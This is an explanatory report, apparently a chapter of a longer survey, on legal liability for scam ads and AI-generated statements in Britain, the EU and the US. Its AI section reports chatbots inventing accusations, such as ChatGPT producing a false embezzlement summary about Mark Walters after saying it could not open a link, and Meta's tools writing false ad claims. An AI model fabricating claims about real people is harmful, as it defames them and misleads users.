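Check My Ads, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses in online advertising, is also promoting a model state law, the SAFE Platforms Act. It compares the law to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who opens an account (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026)). A closer precedent is the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, which requires online marketplaces to verify the identity and bank details of sellers with at least 200 sales and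 $5,000 in revenue over a year.

A duty to verify advertisers avoids some of the difficulty courts have had with Section 230, because the platform has to identify the advertiser but does not have to judge whether the ad is true. A platform might still argue that the duty treats it as a publisher if the penalty depends on the ad being a scam, as it does in Taiwan. A flat penalty for running any unverified ad would be easier to defend and simpler to apply, but it would also affect legitimate advertisers, such as an ice cream shop.

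The state version is also weak because advertisers on Facebook can choose their audience by state. A scammer whom Meta stopped in one state for lack of identification might spend the same money in another, as happened between Taiwan and its neighbors.

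## Britain and the European Union: online rules without Section 230

If Section 230 is why American standards lapsed, the same companies should have followed stricter standards in Britain and the European Union, where no law protects them as much. This is easiest to check in British advertising, because one body applies much the same rules to television commercials and Instagram posts.

### Clearance on British television

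A British television commercial goes through these steps:

1. The advertising agency sends a script, with evidence for its claims, to Clearcast, a company that the main commercial broadcasters own.
2. Clearcast's staff compare the script with the broadcast advertising code and may ask for changes or better evidence.
3. They watch the finished ad and decide whether stations may run it and whether it needs limits, such as a late time slot.
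4. After the broadcast, anyone can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry pays for through a small levy on advertising.
5. If the ASA finds a breach, the station must withdraw, change or reschedule the ad. This is a condition of its license from Ofcom, the communications regulator. A station that persistently runs such ads risks a fine or the loss of its license, according to the ASA.

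The American television code had only a seal to take away.

The ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres* reports that the authority published 21 rulings on television ads in 2025 and found breaches in 15. Those 15 equal 0.03 percent of the ads Clearcast saw in 2024, which implies that Clearcast sees about 50,000 a year. The percentage makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the ASA formally investigates few of the ads that people complain about, and viewers rarely complain about a false claim they believe.

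The regulators also give companies many chances before escalating. The ASA issued 27 rulings against the teleshopping company Sit-Up from January 2012 onward, mostly over misleading prices and product descriptions, before it referred two of the company's channels to Ofcom.

### The same rules after publication

The advertising industry set up the ASA's system in 1961. It already covered paid ads on websites, and in March 2011 the ASA extended its remit to the claims companies make on their own sites and social media pages.

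Nobody has to clear online ads in advance. The ASA finds out about a problem ad from a complaint or its own monitoring and asks the advertiser to change it, and most advertisers do. If one refuses, the ASA can't impose a fine. It can put the company's name on a list designed to appear when customers search for the company, buy search ads that name the offender, and ask search engines and social networks to remove the material. Influencers who repeatedly hide that they are advertising go on a separate list for up to three months. As a last resort, the ASA refers the advertiser to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. The ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* notes that those officials decide whether to act. Since April 2025, another regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to fine businesses up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for misleading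 consumers.

ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* breaks the complaints down by medium:

| Medium | Complaints, 2024 | Complaints, 2025 | Ads complained about, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, all kinds | 20,423 | 20,728 | 18,077 |
| Online, influencer posts only | 4,057 | 3,335 | 3,047 |
| Television | 12,383 | 15,137 | 3,840 |
| Radio | 980 | 722 | 452 |
| National newspapers | 249 | 172 | 153 |

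Television ads drew about four complaints each on average, while nearly every online complaint concerned a different ad. When a regulator acts on one television commercial, it deals with something millions of people saw, but online it has to repeat the work thousands of times.

The outcomes differ even more. In 2025 the ASA upheld complaints or took action over 58 broadcast ads, about 1 percent of the broadcast cases it resolved. For ads in all other media, most of them online, the figure was 2,966, or 14 percent. Clearance probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it. Only 15 percent of the broadcast complaints were about misleading claims, compared with 65 percent of the others, and factual claims are easier to rule on than matters of taste.

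The ASA has tried to make up for the missing check with software. Its system collects online ads, screens them with AI and flags possible breaches, which staff then review. It processed nearly 60 million ads in 2025, according to the ASA's annual report. In one trial the system assessed nearly 6,000 alcohol ads against all the alcohol rules, and 96 percent appeared to comply. The software works best with a definite rule, such as one that names a phrase or image it can search for. In 2025, for example, the ASA ruled that the phrase "weight-loss injections" or a picture of an injection pen can amount to advertising a prescription-only medicine to the public, which is illegal.

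The ASA's work led to 22,383 ads being changed or removed in 2025, down from 33,903 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret because the total depends on which industries the ASA decides to examine. According to the ASA, 84 percent of the ads affected in 2024 were unpaid material, mostly on companies' own websites and accounts. Being publicly named for breaking the rules can hurt a company that has a website and a reputation.

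Britain has also made one rule stricter online than on television. Since January 2026, television stations may not show ads for identifiable "less healthy" food and drink before 9 p.m., and larger companies may not pay for such ads online at all. A late time slot would have little effect online, where people see the same ad at different times.

### Influencers

Influencers must also make their ads recognizable as ads, but no body like Clearcast checks their posts before publication. The ASA first measured their compliance in a 2021 study of Instagram. It repeated the study in 2024, using its AI system and adding TikTok. ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) then examined travel, a sector where compliance had been poor.

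| Sample | Ads clearly disclosed |
|---|---|
| 122 British Instagram accounts, 2021 | 35% |
| The accounts from the 2021 study, 2024 | 49% |
| 509 British Instagram and TikTok accounts, 2024 | 57% |
| 276 travel ads on both platforms, November 2025 | 20% |

The ASA's annual report compares compliance rates of 35 percent and 57 percent, but the two studies covered different accounts. The rise to 49 percent among accounts the ASA had monitored, highlighted in Lewis Silkin's *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025), is the fairer measure of change. The ASA partly credits that monitoring, and it may be right, but about half of these accounts' ads still broke the disclosure rule. In the travel study, 69 percent of ads had no disclosure at all.

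Disclosure was also inconsistent elsewhere in Europe. In February 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the results of a "sweep" in which consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 576 influencers. Of these, 97 percent posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it. The authorities marked 358 for further investigation. The Commission's figure can't be compared directly with the ASA's, because it measures the share of influencers who consistently disclosed rather than the share of ads that were labeled. An influencer who labeled nine ads out of ten would fail the Commission's test but do well on the ASA's.

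In every country, influencers are liable for the posts they write, so Section 230 is irrelevant here. Influencers ignore the rule in both Europe and the United States because there are so many of them and nobody reviews posts before they go up.

### Immunity with conditions

European law gave platforms less protection than Section 230. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable for unlawful content it does not know about, but it must act promptly once it does. Governments may not require it to monitor everything. This is close to the American rule for booksellers. Kenneth Zeran, whose number appeared on the fake Oklahoma City T-shirt ads, would have had a case under the directive from his first call to AOL. The directive set no fines and left the details to each country.

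A famous victim could get a platform to act. In 2018 Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance journalist, sued Facebook for defamation over fake investment ads that used his face. An American court would probably have dismissed the suit. Facebook settled in January 2019, gave £3 million to an anti-scam project at the charity Citizens Advice, and added a tool for British users to report scam ads. But in its 2024 forecasts, Meta still treated liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain as something that might come later, so its staff evidently did not think the company was already liable, even after two decades of notice-based liability.

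In December 2025 the EU's highest court went much further, in a case from Romania that closely resembles Zeran's. Someone had posted a classified ad that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had spread. The court held that data protection law required the site to identify that the ad contained sensitive personal information and check the advertiser's identity before publishing it. It also held that the E-Commerce Directive was no defense. For ads of this kind, the ruling in effect requires clearance. How far it reaches beyond classified sites is still in dispute.

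Germany thought the directive too weak against hate speech and passed its Network Enforcement Act in 2017. Social networks with more than two million German users had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within a week. They also had to publish figures on complaints. The maximum fine was €50 million. The authorities fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for undercounting complaints, and Telegram €5.125 million in 2022 for lacking a proper complaints channel and a legal contact in Germany. Neither fine was for leaving up a particular post. EU law replaced most of the act in 2024.

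In 2018 the EU also extended its broadcasting rules to video-sharing services such as YouTube. These services had to take "appropriate measures" to protect children from harmful videos and everyone from incitement to violence, and to apply basic advertising standards to the ads they sold. A television station is responsible for every program it shows, whereas a video service only has to take adequate measures. Each country set its own penalties. Britain's version, which ended in July 2025, allowed fines of up to 5 percent of revenue or £250,000, whichever was greater. The regulator, Ofcom, issued its largest fine under these rules in 2024, when it fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate information about parental controls.

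### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the notice rule and adds duties about how platforms operate. Services must explain why they removed a post, hear appeals, label ads and show who paid for them. Stricter rules apply to services that at least 10 percent of the EU's population uses each month. The companies that run them must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, reduce those risks, submit to independent audits and publish a database of their ads (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, as a search engine. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding promises instead.

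By early December 2026 the Commission had announced three fines:

- X, €120 million in December 2025, for selling "verified" check marks that misled users, for an inadequate ad database and for obstructing researchers.
- The Chinese marketplace Temu, €200 million. The Commission accepted its plan to put things right in October 2026 (Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026)).
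- AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million in July 2026 for failing to curb sales of unsafe and counterfeit goods (ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026)).

TikTok avoided a fine over its ad database by promising to fix it. Meta also committed to complaint systems that users can find easily, and the Commission accepted its commitments on November 30, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

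On December 3, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (Xinhua, *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). Millions of these ads, some with AI-generated images of public figures, had been shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. It wants the company to verify advertisers' identities and share early warnings with banks. Meta can still respond before any final decision.

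This finding is the clearest evidence against blaming Section 230 alone, because European law protected Meta less than American law did and the scams appeared anyway. It also shows that Europe can threaten platforms with large fines, which the United States so far has not done. The maximum fine is six percent of annual revenue, which for Meta in 2024 was almost $10 billion. That is about what Meta's staff estimated it would cost in the first year to verify advertisers and reject those it could not verify. A fine near the maximum would therefore change the company's calculation, but one the size of AliExpress's, about $630 million, probably would not.

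In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that a platform would have to compensate banks that had refunded fraud victims if it left the fraudulent material up after a warning.

### Britain's duty on fraudulent ads

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows even larger fines, of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Since March 2025 it has required services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to remove such content once they know of it. A separate duty requires the largest social networks and search engines to run "proportionate systems and processes" to keep users from encountering fraudulent paid ads and to take down quickly any they learn about. Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) specifies that an ad counts as fraudulent only if it amounts to one of the listed crimes, such as fraud by false representation or selling financial services without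 authorization. The ASA still handles ads that are merely misleading.

In July 2026 Ofcom published a draft code on how to comply. Platforms would check that people who open advertising accounts really work for the businesses they name, confirm that financial advertisers have legal permission, and ban fraudsters. Platforms that offer AI tools for writing ads would have to test those tools for weaknesses. Ofcom says no major platform does all of this now. The government backed the proposals on December 1, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026), but the final code may not appear until mid-2027. The act already covers scammers' ordinary posts, so for now the law is stricter about those than about most of their paid ads. The duty covers only the British side of each service, so some blocked ads may move to other countries, as they did after Taiwan's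 verification law.

Ofcom has collected little of the money it has fined providers under the act. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, counted 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of that amount. Most of the fined services are small and based abroad. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, nearly all of it for having no age checks, and the site then introduced them. A fine can evidently change a service's behavior whether or not Ofcom collects it.

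### Objections and replies

Critics of notice-based rules fear that platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe. Valentino (2022), in *Hitting Refresh*, an undergraduate thesis comparing Germany with the United States, argues that German law invited "heckler's vetoes," in which people report reasonable posts to get them taken down. The platforms' first published figures under the 2017 act suggest that they did not simply remove whatever people reported. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 percent of the items reported under the act, Facebook 21 percent and Twitter 11 percent. These figures leave out posts that the companies removed under their own rules, which the law may have led them to tighten.

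In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a research center, studied comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, and judged between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of them lawful, depending on the country and platform. But commenters or page owners may have deleted some of the comments, and the study had no American sample for comparison, so it does not show that European law was the cause. The DSA's defenders reply that it entitles users in Europe to a reason and an appeal when a platform removes their posts, neither of which Section 230 requires.

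Americans object that Europe is regulating their speech. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that EU law allows a national court to order Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The US government denounced the fine on X, and in December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the DSA. Defenders reply that the act covers only services offered in Europe. Peers notes that nearly half the companies under its strictest rules are not American, and the two largest fines went to Chinese marketplaces. This answers the charge that Europe singles out American companies, but it does not fully answer the worry about speech, since a platform that applies one set of rules everywhere may change what Americans see to satisfy EU regulators.

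The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a Washington court in August 2025 and refused to pay the £20,000 fine that followed. A foreign site can instead avoid the Online Safety Act by blocking British users. People elsewhere keep their access, but British adults lose the site's lawful material too.

Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission took two years to fine X, and two years and seven months to reach a preliminary finding on Meta's scam ads. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but a legal challenge delayed the list of services with extra duties to July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023*. The technology secretary pressed Ofcom about the timetable in late 2025 (Kendall 2025, in *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*). Some of the delay comes from a fair procedure, which lets a company read the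 evidence, reply and go to court. The FCC gave ABC none of these opportunities before ordering its stations to apply early for renewal.

Griffiths defends Ofcom's early focus on small services, saying they posed specific risks to British users, and expects larger companies to be more likely to pay their fines. He has also suggested changes to the law. Ofcom can ask a court to order a site blocked or cut off from its income, but not merely because the site has ignored a fine. If Parliament allowed that, Ofcom's power over websites would be closer to its power over television licenses, though a judge would make the decision.

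## AI-written ads, search answers and false statements about people: who is the speaker

Section 230 and Europe's notice rules protect a company from liability only for material that someone else supplied. When a company's own software writes an ad, a search summary or a chatbot's answer, a court has to decide whether the company supplied it. On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court in northern California, ruled on that question in two suits over the same kind of stock fraud on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta lost one and won the other.

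### Two rulings in one day

*Bouck v. Meta* concerns scam ads that used the names and faces of well-known people in finance. One showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, offering free stock training with returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. The ads led to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers urged people to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings and offered to cover up to 80 percent of their losses. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 over eight days in January 2025. It fell to 15 cents after the market learned that the scammers' partners had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them. The investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026).

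In their *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the investors alleged that Meta's AI tools generate hundreds of variations of fraudulent ads, and they counted at least 86 versions featuring Subramanian. They blamed three tools that Meta offers advertisers. Flexible Format chooses which images to show and how to lay them out. Dynamic Creative recombines the advertiser's pictures, text and sound into many versions. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and to make or alter images.

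Seeborg applied the material contribution test from the *Roommates.com* case, which asks whether a site helped to make the content unlawful. He found it plausible that Meta's software had written some of the false statements that made these ads unlawful. He relied on Jeff Horwitz's experiment for Reuters, in which Meta's AI tool added lines about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck." Seeborg wrote that Horwitz had not thought of that language and that "it was all Meta." The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) includes long extracts from the opinion.

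Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Seeborg agreed that the software would not have produced such lines without the scammers' "inspiration," but he still considered the lines Meta's creation. He was ruling only on allegations, which a judge must accept as true at that stage. Nobody had yet shown which words in the Subramanian ads, if any, Meta's software had written.

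The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated. Ads used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, along with invented quotations, to draw people into a WhatsApp group where an impostor recommended shares in Pheton Holdings. The shares lost about 90 percent of their value within minutes on July 29, 2025. Suddeth's lawyers said the scammers alone had made the ads, but argued that Meta's algorithms had "developed" them by making them more visible.

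In his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg called this allegation "nothing more than an averment of facilitation." He followed two Ninth Circuit decisions. One protected a website whose features connected a man with the drug dealer who sold him a fatal dose, and the other protected the dating app Grindr after men assaulted an underage boy they met on it. In both cases, the software worked the same way regardless of what its users were planning.

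Meta can lose its legal protection because its AI wrote a few sentences of a fraudulent ad, but not because its delivery system found the people most likely to fall for it. The delivery may have mattered more to the victims, but fraud law forbids false statements, so the question is who wrote them. The housing cases against Facebook turned out differently because the Fair Housing Act also covers steering ads away from protected groups, which made Meta's choice of audience part of the alleged violation.

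Suddeth also argued that a person's name and face are intellectual property, and that Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims. Seeborg rejected the argument because the Ninth Circuit limits that exception to federal rights such as copyright and trademark. In 2021 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, took the opposite view in a suit by Karen Hepp, a television newscaster whose photograph appeared in a dating ad on Facebook. An impersonated adviser in Philadelphia may therefore have a claim that an adviser in Los Angeles does not.

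Seeborg let the advisers try again, but they did not copy the *Bouck* theory. They dropped their claims about the ads and now say the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). Meta called this concession "fatal" and asked Seeborg in May to end the case. He had not ruled by early August.

### When software reviews the ad

A plaintiff who overcomes Section 230 must still prove a claim under ordinary law. The investors in *Bouck* accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud, which under California law requires actual knowledge of the particular wrong. Seeborg accepted that knowing about scams in general is not enough, and that an ad's passing routine review does not usually prove knowledge. But he found these ads "facially ridiculous." The Subramanian ad promised a one-day return three to four times what American shares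 return in an average year. He thought that if it passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew it was a fraud.

Meta replied that its review relies heavily on software. Seeborg called this answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen to screen ads with software and could not use that choice to plead ignorance. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked its AI tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

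Two law professors found this reasoning hasty. Eric Goldman writes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on his blog, that the judge stumbled upon the question of when a machine "knows" something and dealt with it superficially. Rebecca Tushnet objects in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on her blog, that the reasoning penalizes Meta for having automated review when it could have had none. The *Prodigy* ruling created the same problem in 1995. She also notes that if the ads were obviously absurd, Meta can question whether the investors reasonably relied on them.

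Tushnet's objection to treating review as knowledge is strong. It has less force against the investors' negligence claim, which Seeborg also allowed, because negligence depends on whether Meta took reasonable care, not on what it knew. The Volokh Conspiracy post gives another reason to doubt that ruling, since California often bars negligence suits over purely financial losses. Meta's argument that software can miss things is also weak for ad claims this crude, and its own software caught some of Horwitz's test ads at once.

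### How the winning argument lost the case

Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on June 11 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. Congress had made securities class actions harder to bring in federal court, and plaintiffs had responded by suing under state law. To stop this, the act bars large class actions under state law that allege a misrepresentation "in connection with" buying or selling a nationally traded security.

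Meta argued that the investors' own theory brought their suit under this ban. If its AI had helped write the ads, Meta said, then the suit concerned Meta's own false statements, which had led people to buy shares. The investors replied that the ads never mentioned China Liberal and only persuaded them to join a chat group. Seeborg answered that the fake endorsements made the groups look respectable, and that nobody would have lost money without buying the stock. If the ads had influenced the decision to buy, the 1998 act applied, and if they had not, Meta had not caused the losses.

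He left the investors free to sue under federal securities law, but Goldman suspects they won't. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that private investors cannot sue someone for merely assisting a securities fraud, and in 2011 that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement counts as its maker. A scammer who approves the finished ad probably has that authority. Meta could therefore contribute enough to an ad to lose Section 230 protection without being liable for it under securities law.

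On July 17 another federal judge in the district, William Orrick, dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that defended Meta, reported three consecutive victories. Investors in two related cases have appealed, according to *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026).

The 1998 act would not help Meta if its AI tool wrote an ad for a fake diet pill, because it covers only securities suits on behalf of more than 50 people. Plaintiffs can still use Seeborg's March reasoning in cases about other kinds of fraud, although no other judge has to follow it.

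### Forrest and the missing records

The earliest of these rulings came in a suit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. In 2019 he learned that Facebook was running ads that appeared to show him endorsing cryptocurrency schemes. He complained repeatedly, wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and sued in California in 2021. A state judge dismissed the case under Section 230. Forrest amended his complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts let much of it go ahead. Forrest said this was the first time Section 230 had not protected a social media company in a US civil case over its advertising business, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Must Face Australian Billionaire Forrest's U.S. Lawsuit* (2024).

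Forrest alleged that scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software determined how the finished ads looked. Pitts held that this raised a factual dispute over whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the ads illegal, so Forrest's claims for negligence and for the use of his likeness survived.

Goldman criticizes the ruling in his blog post *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. Pitts acknowledged that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked, and Goldman thinks many judges would have required that explanation before allowing the case to continue. He compares the ruling with *Goddard v. Google*, a 2009 decision that protected Google even though its keyword tool had suggested the phrase "free ringtone" to advertisers whose ringtones were not free. He also complains that courts have relied on the phrase "neutral tools"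 since *Roommates.com* without defining it.

It has been hard to find out what the tools did, and Meta is partly to blame. On August 10, 2026, Pitts ruled that the company had failed to preserve data on how its software altered the scam ads, though it should have known from 2019 that this data would be central to any Section 230 defense. Meta said it had needed two years to discover that the data existed, which Pitts called "simply not credible," according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026). Although the headline says Meta "hid" evidence, Pitts found gross negligence and did not find that the company had meant to destroy evidence.

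The court's penalty against Meta may decide the case. Where an ad's delivery records are incomplete, the court will presume that every alteration Meta's software created for that ad appeared in a version people saw. Meta must also pay some of Forrest's legal costs. A newspaper that rewrote an advertiser's copy would have had the printed page as a record. On Facebook, two people may see different versions of the same ad, and only Meta can say who wrote which part, if it has kept the records.

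### Answers that a company publishes itself

In the advertising cases, Meta can at least point to a scammer who wanted the ad. Search summaries and chatbot answers have no such third party, because the company's own software writes them for whoever asks.

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. In 2026 a court in Munich ruled that they are Google's own words. The European protection for hosts covers only information provided by users, so a company is responsible for its own statements even before anyone complains. In Germany, a person can ask a court to forbid a false statement without proving fault, but a claim for damages requires at least negligence. The Munich ruling does not bind other German courts, although a Hamburg court took a similar approach in September 2025, when it barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating its chatbot Grok's false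 claim that the campaign group Campact lived on tax money. In Frankfurt the same month, a doctors' association lost a case over an AI Overview about a surgical procedure because the court did not find the summary, read as a whole, to be false.

American defamation law puts more weight on fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice," meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. A Georgia court applied these rules to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

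Mark Walters hosts a radio program on gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website on the same subject, asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights foundation's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. When he gave it a link, it replied that it could not open the link but produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation was suing Walters for embezzling its money while he was its treasurer. Walters was not a party to the suit and had never been the foundation's treasurer. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

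In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds, each sufficient on its own:

- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and he had the real complaint.
- Walters had not proved fault. Cason treated him as a public figure and saw no evidence of actual malice. He would also have lost under the negligence standard, because he had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently.
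- Walters had suffered no harm and was not entitled to damages that the law sometimes presumes.

Cason also refused to treat the release of an imperfect model as negligence in itself, since that would make OpenAI liable for every mistake. But OpenAI's victory has limited value as a precedent, because the only reader who saw the statement was skeptical, checked it and told nobody who believed it. The warnings would carry less weight if customers had acted on what they read. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025, alleges that customers canceled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

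Robby Starbuck, who campaigns on social media against corporate diversity programs, is suing Google over statements by Bard, the predecessor to Gemini. He says Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, which is still at an early stage (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law," but thought ordinary defamation precedents were enough to decide whether the suit could go forward.

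Adams has not decided whether Google is liable. Starbuck is almost certainly a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. One of his theories, which he got from the chatbot, is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Adams declined to reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence, because she could not rule out that an AI system can examine its own programming. The chatbot's account is poor proof, because a program that could produce false accusations of crimes against Starbuck could just as easily produce a false account of how Google had programmed it. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the January 6 attack on the Capitol. He dropped that suit after a settlement under which he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

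A model has no beliefs for a court to examine, so actual malice has to be found in the people who run it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in a 2023 article, *Large Libel Models?*, that a company can be liable if it is told that its program keeps producing a particular falsehood and doesn't take reasonable steps to block it. This is close to a bookseller's liability, and it would help someone like Starbuck, who says he complained to Google. But blocking can be crude. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, and the block also affected everyone else with his name.

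### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

The simplest argument against protecting AI output is that Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. No source contained the embezzlement story about Walters before ChatGPT produced it, so nobody else could have provided it.

Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have both said publicly that it should not protect AI-generated text. Courts give little weight to what lawmakers say about a statute 27 years after passing it, but Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested a similar view at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023. He said that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing or digesting content and would lose protection. The Court then decided that case without interpreting Section 230. OpenAI did not rely on the law in *Walters*. A 2023 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have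 expressly excluded generative AI from Section 230, but Congress did not pass it. Either side can cite that failure, as evidence that Congress wanted to keep the protection or that it thought none existed.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at a technology trade group, made the opposite case in Techdirt in 2023. She argued that a model produces nothing until a user types a request, and that it composes its reply from patterns in what other people have written. Section 230 also covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and summarizing fits that description. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, apply the same logic to advertising in a note on *Bouck*. They think a generative tool should count as neutral because it depends on the user's input and works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

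Some older decisions support this view. In 2016 a federal appeals court protected Google from a lawsuit by Colin O'Kroley, who had searched for himself and found a snippet that showed his name right after text from another case about indecency with a child. Google's software had joined the two unrelated entries when it shortened a legal web page. In 2019 another appeals court protected search engines that had turned fake locksmiths' addresses into pins on a map.

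These cases do not extend as far as Miers's argument requires. The words in O'Kroley's snippet were on the original page, and the locksmiths had supplied their false addresses, but nobody had supplied the accusation against Walters. The phrase about digesting content comes from the definition of which services qualify for Section 230, and a service that qualifies still has to show that the information came from someone else. The Katten lawyers' argument would also cover a copywriter who writes whatever any client orders, since she works the same way for honest and dishonest clients, but no court would call her a neutral tool.

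Their note identifies a problem with *Bouck*, however. Seeborg described parts of the ads as Meta's own creation, when he could have said that Meta had materially contributed to them. Someone who aids a false advertiser usually has to know about the fraud to be liable. But a company that creates a false ad can be directly liable without proof of intent under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets businesses sue over false advertising. If other courts adopt Seeborg's wording, a company that offers an AI writing tool could be liable to its customers' competitors for false claims it never noticed.

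A middle view is that protection depends on what the user asked for and what the model added. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley of Stanford, came close to this view. It worked through examples and found that protection varied with how a system produced its text. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to turn "my neighbor steals packages" into a polite letter. He has supplied the libel, and the chatbot has only reworded it. If he asks what is known about his neighbor and the chatbot invents a theft conviction, the libel is the chatbot's. A summary that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake is closer to the first case.

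The middle view fits the *Roommates.com* test best, since that test distinguishes correcting a user's spelling from deleting the word "not." It is harder to apply when the user and the model both contribute to the unlawful content. If a scammer asks for "an ad with amazing returns" and the model writes "40 percent a day," the fraudulent purpose came from the scammer and the false claim from the model. Courts would also need the prompt and the output for each disputed statement, and the Forrest case shows what happens when a company has not kept them.

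Miers worries most about cost. Without immunity, she argues, developers would have to defend endless lawsuits over what users prompt their models to produce, and small developers would restrict their models heavily or give up. OpenAI's win in *Walters* on ordinary defamation law is somewhat reassuring, but the case took nearly two years and a full exchange of evidence, over a statement that had harmed nobody. Few small developers could pay for that. Requiring people to notify the company before suing would remove many such cases and still leave a remedy for those the company ignored.

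Companies may also turn to the First Amendment. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, argues that a platform that loses Section 230 protection by adding its own content should gain constitutional protection for that content as its own expression. The firm concedes that an August 2026 ruling against Meta in California casts doubt on whether courts will accept this argument. Even if they do, it would do little to protect companies over scam ads, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. For statements about public figures, the actual malice rule already provides constitutional protection.

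As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have held that Section 230 protects text composed by a company's generative model. In *Suddeth*, it protected only the distribution of ads that scammers had written. The rulings against Meta in *Bouck* and *Forrest* rested on the allegations alone. Meta was due to ask Judge Pitts by the end of the year to dismiss Forrest's case on immunity grounds, and he would rule on evidence of what the tools had actually done to the ads.

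## Suits over design: social media feeds and chatbots

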